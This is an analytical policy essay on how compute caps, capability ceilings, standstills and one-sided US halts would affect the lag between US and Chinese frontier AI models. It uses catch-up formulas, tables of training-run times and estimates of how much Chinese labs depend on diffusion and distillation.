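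According to the law firm, the threshold could still change, as it is open to public comment until 19 January. The Commerce Department can also grant licences.

### Forecasts of a wider lag

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect on its lag depends on how good the later model is. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at launch. If Moonshot used the extra six months to build a better model that was also 4.4 months behind at launch, its lag, averaged over the time between releases, would grow by three months because the old model would remain its best for longer. If it released the planned model six months late, the lag at launch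 would be over ten months. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's as long as other Chinese labs kept releasing strong models in between.

Z.ai was already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. This is some evidence that losing distilled data slows Chinese labs, though it comes from one anonymous person. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a new version of a model with 750 billion parameters, which Z.ai says performs like models three or four times its size.

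Other companies reported similar trouble. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Even before the rule, Epoch AI expected the compute gap to widen, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips each. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. After that, much depends on Chinese manufacturing. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions also give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, but not until the late 2030s if the US also cuts off key equipment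 and components.

AI that does AI research could widen the lag even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. The leader can run more AI researchers than the follower, and better ones, because its best model is months ahead. Better AI researchers also produce the next model sooner. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in research as noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become game-changing within a few years. According to a summary by IFP, an American think tank, the July employees' letter claims that frontier companies are already close to fully automating AI research.

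### A steady lag so far

None of these pressures had clearly widened the lag by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI suggests this is because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much either, though it calls this a weak guess. The gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat, and the head of Zhipu has said the real gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), the commenter StanislavKrym noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a level that a US model had first passed on 23 April. That is a lag of six months, in line with earlier ones, but the estimate is sensitive to tiny differences in score. K3.1 Pro is within a point of Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in Epoch's September data, and Epoch's usual rule treats scores that close as equal. By that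 rule, K3.1 Pro would be level with every model in the September data and at most about two months behind.

Both readings contradict the idea that the lag was already growing. They provide little evidence about the new rule, which came almost four weeks after K3.1 Pro. Models that Chinese labs trained on rented chips before November could keep the lag short well into 2027.

### Equal models in unequal numbers

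While the frontier moves, extra compute gives the leader larger training runs and faster research, and so a lead of some months. If a limit fixed the frontier, the leader could no longer turn its chips into a better model, and the follower could in time build one just as good. The leader could still run many more copies of its own. The number is

working copies = compute used for deployment ÷ compute needed per copy

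RAND describes these copies as virtual employees who could work in fields such as drug discovery and logistics. If American and Chinese models were equally good and efficient, nine times the compute would let the United States run nine times as many copies. Parrack calls this ratio something of a floor. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China uses half a unit for research. If one American lab also used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China 0.5, a ratio of 17. If three American labs each used half a unit, the ratio would be 15.

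The ratio also depends on how much compute each copy needs. If a Chinese model needed only a third as much as an equally good American one, a ninefold lead in compute would shrink to a threefold lead in copies, at least until the American labs adopted the same methods. A lead in copies may also not be permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on whether an AI lead could compound, distinguishes convergence in capabilities from convergence in economic outcomes, but notes that dominant technological leads, such as Britain's in machinery, have always eroded.

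At first, however, a limit on research could increase the American lead in the number of AI copies at work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a hypothetical AI company that uses 64 percent of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. If the company cuts the research share to 19 percent, the customer share rises to 51 percent, and it can serve about 2.7 times as many requests with the same chips. A Chinese lab that was still approaching the limit would need to keep more of its chips in research.

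## What each kind of limit would freeze

More chips turn into a better model only while the rules let the leader build one. The four kinds of limit differ in what they stop, and so in what they do to the gap between the best US and Chinese models:

| Limit | What stops | What continues | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Growth of the largest training runs | Better methods, more chips, smaller runs | Shrinks if the follower can afford a run at the cap, but a difference in methods remains |
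| Capability ceiling | Progress beyond the set level | The followers' climb, cheaper models | Closes when the followers reach the ceiling |
| Standstill | All work that improves models | Use of existing models | Stays as it was |
| One-sided halt | US progress | Chinese progress | Closes, and may then reverse |

### A compute cap in round numbers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's capability as a straight line in the logarithm of its training compute:

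capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In the simplest version, better methods raise b, which adds the same amount of capability to a small training run as to a large one. Capability then depends only on effective compute, which is training compute times algorithmic efficiency.

The following case is stylised and does not describe any real pair of labs. A leader trains its models with 10²⁷ FLOP, exactly at the cap, and a follower uses 10²⁶. Efficiency triples every year, and the follower is six months behind in methods, so the leader's methods are √3 ≈ 1.7 times as efficient. The leader's effective compute is

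10 × 1.7 ≈ 17 times the follower's

The cap keeps the leader at 10²⁷ FLOP. Once the follower has enough chips to train at the cap too, the tenfold difference in compute is gone and only the factor of 1.7 remains. On the logarithmic scale, about four fifths of the gap has closed.

The last fifth doesn't close by itself. Both labs keep improving their methods, and as long as the follower gets each improvement six months late, it stays behind by a factor of 1.7. Its calendar lag would then be six months, about the same as the Chinese lag today. The gap in points would still be much smaller than before the cap, because the frontier advances more slowly when only methods improve.

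The difference in methods could also grow. A compute cap limits the size of each training run but not the number of experiments, so a US lab with 3.5 times the chips of its Chinese competitor could still test far more ideas below the cap. It would also have a stronger reason to keep the results secret, since better methods would be its only way to stay ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the frontier, assumes for simplicity that everyone benefits from new methods. It acknowledges that secrecy could slow these developers substantially, though they would still catch up in the long run if at least some progress were shared.

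### Who could reach the cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a strict limit on training compute. One puts it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁹, and a run at the highest of these caps takes

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

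The same calculation for other caps and clusters gives:

| Cap | 760 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 38 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 104 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The first column shows roughly the largest foreign data centre that a Chinese company has been able to rent without a US licence since November. That would be enough for the largest training run allowed under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run allowed under a cap of 10²⁷ would need something like 100,000 chips for most of a year. DeepSeek, which press reports credited with 50,000 Nvidia chips, would have to use all of them for 19 months. A follower that could manage only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have less than a third of the compute allowed under that cap, in addition to the difference in methods.

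A high cap may also restrict no one at first. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts today's training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, so the leaders could make their runs ten times larger before reaching a cap of 10²⁷.

A very low cap has the opposite problem, because it would bring the best models close to a standstill. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took almost ten times as much compute as the strictest limit allows, and the US frontier models probably took much more. If the rule lets everyone keep their existing models, the leader keeps one that nobody may train again with as much compute. To match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a follower would need methods a thousand times as efficient.

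The two proposals with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other to 10²⁰. At the lower speed, a run at the cap would take more than three years even if no operation went to waste, so the speed limit would constrain labs long before the cap did. At the higher speed, it would take just under four months. A speed limit removes one advantage of richer labs, which could otherwise finish the same run sooner by using more chips.

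### What a cap does to the methods

Researchers test new methods with compute, so a cap on compute might also slow the development of methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much compute past innovations had needed. Its dataset contains 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in its Llama 3 models or DeepSeek used in V3, including those kept from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to add up the FLOP of the experiments and record the speed of the hardware.

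Many of these inventions took little compute to develop. The experiments for the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, because they only make the same calculation run faster and can be tested without a full training run. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a technique for training large models across many chips, was developed on the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s.

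Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under two very strict caps. The first limited total operations to what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. The second limited the hardware to eight H100s. About half of the innovations were possible under each. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

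Both caps are far stricter than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on a single run, let alone 10²⁷. However, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the hardware by a factor of 2.1. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation that needs real training would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The strictest proposed cap would then start to restrict research, but a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP still would not.

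The dataset leaves out failed experiments, post-training innovations and whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. It also leaves out many later tests of whether a method still worked in large models. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully than they did when they had plenty.

The later, larger tests matter because some methods help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the innovations they did not test added less than another factor of ten.

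To find the rest, they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, they got a factor of 77. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training text account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations.

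In the straight-line formula, such methods raise k rather than b, and a lab barred from training larger models gets less out of them. Forethought calculates that with training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, or grown 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. At the slower rate, a follower six months behind in methods would trail by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7. A hard cap would therefore slow the frontier more than people had thought and leave a smaller gap between it and its followers.

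The estimate is uncertain for today's models, since 10²⁷ FLOP is a billion times 10¹⁸. Forethought notes that there may be many undiscovered improvements in the newest range of run sizes, in which case progress under a cap could be faster than in the past.

The two studies are compatible because Barnett counts inventions, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one is worth. The Transformer took relatively little compute to develop compared with other inventions in Barnett's dataset, and it was by far the most valuable invention Gundlach and colleagues measured. A cap would hardly have prevented its discovery but would have reduced its benefit.

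*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this idea, a model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, a compute cap would make capability level off, however many new algorithms AI researchers produced. The leader would reach the plateau first, the follower would reach it later, and the remaining factor of 1.7 would disappear.

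Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also expect algorithmic progress to slow if compute growth slows, because in their model it is driven by spending on compute. That argument applies to a slowdown in total compute. Under a cap on single training runs, companies could keep buying chips for experiments, and US companies could buy more than Chinese ones.

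### Post-training under a cap

If the cap counts only the FLOP of new models, developers can keep improving old ones through post-training, as Moonshot did with K3. One of the eight proposals therefore has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

Even that leaves plenty of room for distillation. The allowance would cover about 130 passes through the data DeepSeek used to distill R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model. Unless a treaty prohibits distillation separately, followers can keep learning from stronger models under almost any compute cap.

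### A capability ceiling

A capability ceiling limits how capable a model can be, but not the compute or methods used to build it. In the stylised case, the factor of 17 would delay a follower but not stop it from reaching the ceiling, because each year better methods would reduce the compute it needs. The leader would also keep improving its methods, and could use them to make an equally capable model cheaper to run, but not to build a more capable one.

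Regulators would need to measure capability well enough to tell when a model exceeds the ceiling. A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* imagined how this could fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that is supposed to make its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, although the standard benchmarks do not show it, and the paper is too general for them to reconstruct what the company did. By the time American and Indian regulators start talking, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied something like the technique. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half and had more confidence in controls on chips and factories, which are physical.

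Vague measurement would help labs at the ceiling more than followers below it. A lab at the ceiling regains a lead if it makes an improvement that the tests miss. A follower is allowed to improve until it reaches the ceiling, so it has little to gain from hiding an improvement.

### Plan A

Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would still train the models, in data centres that both governments can audit. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AIs were roughly at the level of the most brilliant people, and spend years using those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The scenario also includes a halt to large-scale AI development for about six months in 2029, before the new system is ready.

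The plan's slower pace would give followers time, and its "total research transparency" would give them the methods. Companies would have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but the weights and much of the training data would remain secret. A Chinese lab could therefore learn how a US model was made but would have to train its own. Some know-how, such as large collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, would still be hard to copy.

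Plan A is almost the reverse of a compute cap in its source of progress. It is meant to hold back new algorithms while letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, according to Forethought. The planners prefer progress to come from compute because inspectors can count chips, whereas algorithms leak. Open research would remove most of the Chinese labs' lag in methods, but progress through larger runs favours the country with more chips, at least until both sides reach the ceiling.

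Tom Davidson calls the plan's additional compute "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it to AI research if the deal broke down. *Plan A*, a later post with suggestions for further work, responds by proposing a variant that mainly limits compute, which would also be easier to enforce. Forethought doubts that regulators could hold back algorithms while compute grows a millionfold, because methods that depend on scale become more obvious as training runs get larger. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, for example, even a bad version of it would stand out today because it might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM.

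### The right to build up to parity

In an online discussion of Plan A, a reader asked how the United States would keep its lead if everyone agreed today to build nothing more powerful than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. China would presumably still close the gap and build its own Mythos. The reader thought China would never accept a pause that kept its models a year behind and would demand parity, "or at least the right to build up to parity". The United States would then have lost its lead. If the deal later collapsed, dozens of labs around the world could try to build superintelligence, instead of only a few American ones.

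One of the plan's authors replied, mainly about secret projects. In the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research. With so little compute, the hidden project would need more than a decade to do what an open project could do in a year. The author rejected the claim that the lead would be gone, arguing that by 2040 better detection would rule out such a project.

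This answers the fear that China could race ahead in secret, but not the point about parity, because Chinese companies could reach the ceiling without hiding anything. Equal models are part of the deal under Plan A, which is meant to let dozens of companies catch up. If the deal collapsed, the United States would still have more chips, but it would have lost its lead in models.

### A standstill

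The reader's objection is strongest against a standstill, because a standstill would require China to stay behind. The gap in points would not change, but the calendar lag would grow by one day every day. After two years of a perfect standstill, a six-month lag would have become two and a half years.

A standstill takes more than a compute cap, since methods would go on improving. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold AI back for longer than a few months. The best-developed proposal of this type comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United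 States and China. It would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
- prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify
- allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

People could keep using existing AI systems. Inspectors could check the limit on training by accounting for the chips' working hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach in detail.

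Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already above the ban's threshold, so DeepSeek could not legally train it again from scratch. A Chinese lab that wanted to match the best US models would have to do it with less compute than R1 took and without the banned research. Labs could still make some progress by applying known methods below the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect models of that size to be considerably more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

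They also list the US technological lead among the things their agreement would give up. The better models would still be ahead when the agreement began, but the lead could no longer grow. Over the decades that the agreement might last, Chinese labs would have time to learn everything that was known at its start.

Even a strict standstill on training would still let labs give reasoning models longer to work on a question. These models often do better with more time, and Barnett warns that this can raise capability without any further training. The country with more chips could do more of this.

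### A one-sided halt

If only the United States stops, the rule doesn't prevent Chinese labs from passing the frontier. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause. Even if China joined, a pause that wasn't enforced elsewhere might fail within a couple of years, when developers in a third country reached the same level.

The six-month estimate roughly equals the present lag, so it assumes that Chinese labs would keep their current pace. It also covers only the time needed to reach the frontier. They could rely on published methods and the outputs of US models to get there. To go further, they would depend on their own research and on far fewer chips than US labs have, so they would probably advance more slowly than US labs did.

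US companies could then study the Chinese models and copy their methods, and when the halt ended, they would have the chips to use those methods in larger training runs. How quickly US companies caught up would depend partly on whether the Chinese labs kept publishing their best work while ahead.

A partial slowdown would also narrow the gap. If US labs progressed at half their old speed and Chinese labs kept theirs, the gap would close half as fast as under a full halt. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is milder still, because US labs could continue all research that doesn't use the newest model. He wants to combine it with tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would slow Chinese labs too, so the gap might hardly shrink.

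## How long catching up would take

If Chinese labs kept their present speed, they would match a frozen US frontier in about six months. But they would have less to copy as they got closer, so near the end they would have to rely mostly on their own research.

### A follower with two sources of progress

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a formula. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's speed is

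speed = a + δG

Here G is the capability gap and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower also closes a share δ of the gap each month through diffusion, which covers everything it gains from the leader's work. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. If the gap is G₀ at the moment of the halt, then t months later it is

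G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀ / a

The number u is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the labs' own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, for example, diffusion contributes 80 percent of the total.

Before the halt, a follower that kept pace with the leader was moving at the leader's speed, a + δG₀. Its calendar lag L was therefore G₀ / (a + δG₀), and dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

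T / L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is always greater than 1, and it rises as the follower depends more on diffusion.

### From six months to twelve

Gan takes estimates of the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The paper puts the US lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms discovered in America.

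If the lag is six months and catching up takes 12 months, the ratio is 2. The formula then gives a u of about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9 / 4.9 ≈ 80 percent of the follower's progress when the halt begins.

To track the catch-up month by month, we can measure capability in months of progress at the leader's pre-freeze pace. The gap is then 6 months, and the follower starts by gaining 1 month of capability per calendar month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month.

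| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |

The follower closes half of the gap in less than four months but needs eight more months to close the rest. Near the end, it improves at only a fifth of its earlier speed, so it reaches rough parity well before exact parity. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the initial gap is 7 points. By Epoch's one-point rule, the follower would reach parity after eight or nine months.

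At one extreme, a follower that gets no diffusion from the leader catches up in exactly its calendar lag, because the halt doesn't slow it down. At the other extreme, a follower that does no research of its own never fully catches up, because its gap shrinks by the same percentage every month. With a six-month lag, though, it would be within one index point after a year.

The second result depends on how Gan models copying. Followers close a constant share of the gap each month, which is equivalent to each of the leader's advances having the same chance of being copied in any given month. Followers therefore copy some advances almost at once and others only after years. If every advance instead took exactly six months to copy, a follower would reproduce the leader's last advance six months after the halt. Its catch-up time would equal its lag, even though all of its progress came from diffusion.

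Real copying is probably somewhere in between. Chinese labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, but Kimi K3 still failed at the hardest browser attacks in the British and American cyber tests. This uneven progress favours Gan's version over a fixed delay, but it doesn't establish the exact shape of the curve.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

The four-to-eight-month lag and the one-year figure are the AI Futures Project's own estimates, and it shows no calculation for either. The lag can be compared with Epoch AI's measurements, which average seven months since 2023. No comparable data exist for the one-year figure, because the United States has never halted frontier AI development.

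If both judgments were right, the share would have to be 80 percent. Gan describes this figure as implied by the model and not directly measured, so citing it as evidence that catching up takes a year would be circular.

It also changes a lot with the assumed lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a lag of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58 percent. Running the formula the other way is more useful, since the lag is the better-known quantity. With s for diffusion's share of progress, it becomes

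T = L × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / s

| Diffusion's share | Catch-up with a 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| 95% | 12.6 | 18.9 | 25.2 |

Parrack estimated that a leading US lab's compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which suggests that Chinese labs get nearly half of their progress from diffusion. If they were six months behind, they would then take about eight months to catch up.

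A newer measurement of the lag, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. If catching up took a year, that lag would require a diffusion share of about 98 percent, which is hard to believe of labs that publish so many methods of their own. If the share were 80 percent, the same lag would give a catch-up time of about six months.

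### When computing power keeps growing

In the simple version, the follower's own research never speeds up. Gan's main calculations drop this assumption:

speed = a × e^(γt) × φ(F) / φ(0) + δG

The factor e^(γt) stands for growing computing power, and φ(F) for how productive research is when a model of capability F helps with it. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows as the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year.

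These calculations cover a future period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, during which research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute. Gan fits the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and finds that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

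Gan then keeps the six-month lag and tries followers that rely less on the leader. In the first four rows, the follower's initial speed stays the same, so more own research makes up for less diffusion:

| Diffusion's share at the start | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0%, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

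Cutting the diffusion share by about a quarter shortens the catch-up time to 9.1 months, and halving the share shortens it to 7.6. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, less than its own lag, because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress.

The second column can be checked against what is known about chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab whose own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed has 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. But Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China, and that leading US labs have about 3.5 times as much as leading Chinese labs. The national ratio implies a research speed of 0.33 and a catch-up time of roughly eight or nine months in the table, while the lab ratio implies 0.53 and roughly six or seven months.

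The one-year estimate could still be right if Chinese labs got much less research out of each chip than American ones, for instance because they lacked good data or top researchers. The compute ratio is also worse than 3.5 for start-ups that are far poorer than Alibaba. But the known compute ratios suggest that catching up would take less than a year, at least if the follower can see everything the leader has built.

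Gan also assumes in the table that the follower's number of chips keeps growing as fast as the leader's. Export controls are meant to prevent that. If the follower's research capacity grew at half the assumed rate, the catch-up time in the main case would rise from 12 months to 13.3. The increase is small because slower growth would have only about a year to add up.

### A leader that only slows down

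Most of the 2026 proposals would slow the US labs without stopping them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) focus on this case in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They want US companies to pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible. They argue that what matters for such a plan is how large the gap would become if the United States slowed down, which today's lag doesn't measure.

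Gan's second proposition gives one answer. If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards

G* = (v − a) / δ

If v is at least as high as a, the follower never overtakes. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so once the follower drew level, it would have only its own research, which is no faster than the leader's. If v is lower than a, the follower overtakes in finite time, provided both keep going long enough.

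If the leader slowed to half its old speed, a follower that started six months behind and kept its full speed would catch up in a year. A compute cap could slow the leader by about that much if training compute and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year, since it would stop the growth in compute but not in efficiency. In Gan's model, with 80 percent diffusion, the follower never catches up. The gap, measured in months of progress at the leader's old speed, falls from 6 to about 2.2 and stays there. The calendar lag falls only to four and a half months, because the slower leader takes longer to make the same progress.

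The disadvantage for the leader is that, with a smaller gap, a follower could catch up in just under seven months instead of 12 if the leader halted completely. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its old speed, which is below the follower's speed of 0.2, the follower would pass it after about 16 months.

When compute keeps growing, the threshold becomes a share of the leader's compute. Gan calculates that the leader stays ahead if it uses at least 0.86 percent of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The figure is low because Gan assumes the follower's research is very weak. If the follower's research matched its chips, the leader would need to use about 6 percent at a compute ratio of nine, or 14 percent at a ratio of 3.5.

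tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice environments for reinforcement learning, espionage, researchers who return from abroad, and the help that US models give to Chinese engineers.

This split resembles Gan's but doesn't match it exactly. Distillation and stolen methods lose their value as the gap closes, as Gan's diffusion term requires, but smuggled chips keep theirs. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If so, those chips are US-derived, but they would be just as useful after a US halt as before it, so they belong under own research in Gan's equation. Practice environments that a lab has already bought would also stay useful.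 Anthropic attributes the Chinese labs' closeness to both export-control loopholes and distillation. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show how much the labs would slow down after a halt.

### Cutting off distillation

The table of followers who rely less on the leader may give the impression that less diffusion means faster catch-up. It does, if the question is what explains today's lag. A follower that keeps pace with little help must be strong on its own. But if someone takes the help away from a given follower, it becomes slower. Gan calculates what several such changes would do from the start of a halt:

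| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 |

In this case, a small cut to the labs' own research delays catching up about as much as the same cut to diffusion. A 10 percent cut to either adds about 0.6 months.

Diffusion would continue even if distillation stopped. In its earlier essay on why America would win, the AI Futures Project pointed out that a company can learn a lot about a competitor's AI by talking to it, reading the papers and documentation, or hiring the people who built it. If distillation made up half of all diffusion, ending it at the moment of the halt would delay catching up by about three months, as the last row shows. If all diffusion ended then, catching up would take about 20 months, according to Gan's formula for a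 follower without diffusion.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, one contributor expects a US lead of years if Washington fully closed off American chips, models and chipmaking tools. In the catch-up model, cutting off access to American AI models alone at the time of a halt produces a lead of years only if all other copying stops too. A cut-off that begins long before a halt has a larger effect. If diffusion ran at half speed while the leader was still advancing, the lag in the simple version would grow from six months towards 12 over several years, and the catch-up time from 12 months towards 24.

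tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it is plausibly important and comparatively fixable. The AI Futures Project adds that US companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so a slower pace combined with a sprint on security might even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. In Gan's terms, the companies would be using the time to lower δ.

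A policy of openness would shorten the catch-up time. If Plan A's research transparency doubled the diffusion rate when the leaders reached a capability ceiling, the time in the simple version would fall from 12 months to about eight.

### Models the follower cannot see

A halt would also freeze models that the followers have never had access to, and counting these can make the gap much longer. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives an example. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53, so the gap between released models seemed to be less than two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and the commenter estimated the gap at about six months when counting it.

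Later scores on Epoch's index put Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, six months behind the public US models. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos, which scored about the same, since 24 February, so the lag is eight months if Mythos is counted.

In Gan's formula, the leader's whole frontier diffuses, whether or not it is public. If the two extra months of progress were visible, the gap would be 8 months instead of 6, and the catch-up time in the simple version would rise from 12 months to about 14. If they stayed completely hidden, the follower would need 12 months to reach the public frontier and another 10 to cover the rest through its own research, at a fifth of the leader's old speed.

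The actual time would fall between 14 and 22 months, because rumours and departing employees reveal something even about secret models, and growing compute would shorten the last part of the catch-up. Secret models could therefore affect the estimate more than the uncertainty about the public lag does. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a temporary pause covers internal models, but a ban on improving such a model doesn't require the company to show it to anyone.

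### Abilities that need large-scale reinforcement learning

The model treats capability as one number, although some abilities are much easier to copy than others. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says distilled data mostly serves as a "cold start" and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

An ability that depends on reinforcement learning should diffuse more slowly than average. If it diffused at half the average rate, the follower would lag by 12 months and take 24 months to catch up, as in the early cut-off case. An index that averages many tests could show parity a year or more before the follower matched the leader in that ability. If negotiators defined a capability ceiling by cyberattack skills, for example, the average lag would be a poor guide to how soon Chinese labs could reach it.

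Catching up would take longer with fewer chips. If a US lab spent two months on reinforcement learning, an equally efficient Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute would need seven months to do the same training. After a halt, the Chinese lab could take that long without falling further behind, because the US lab would no longer be advancing as it is today.
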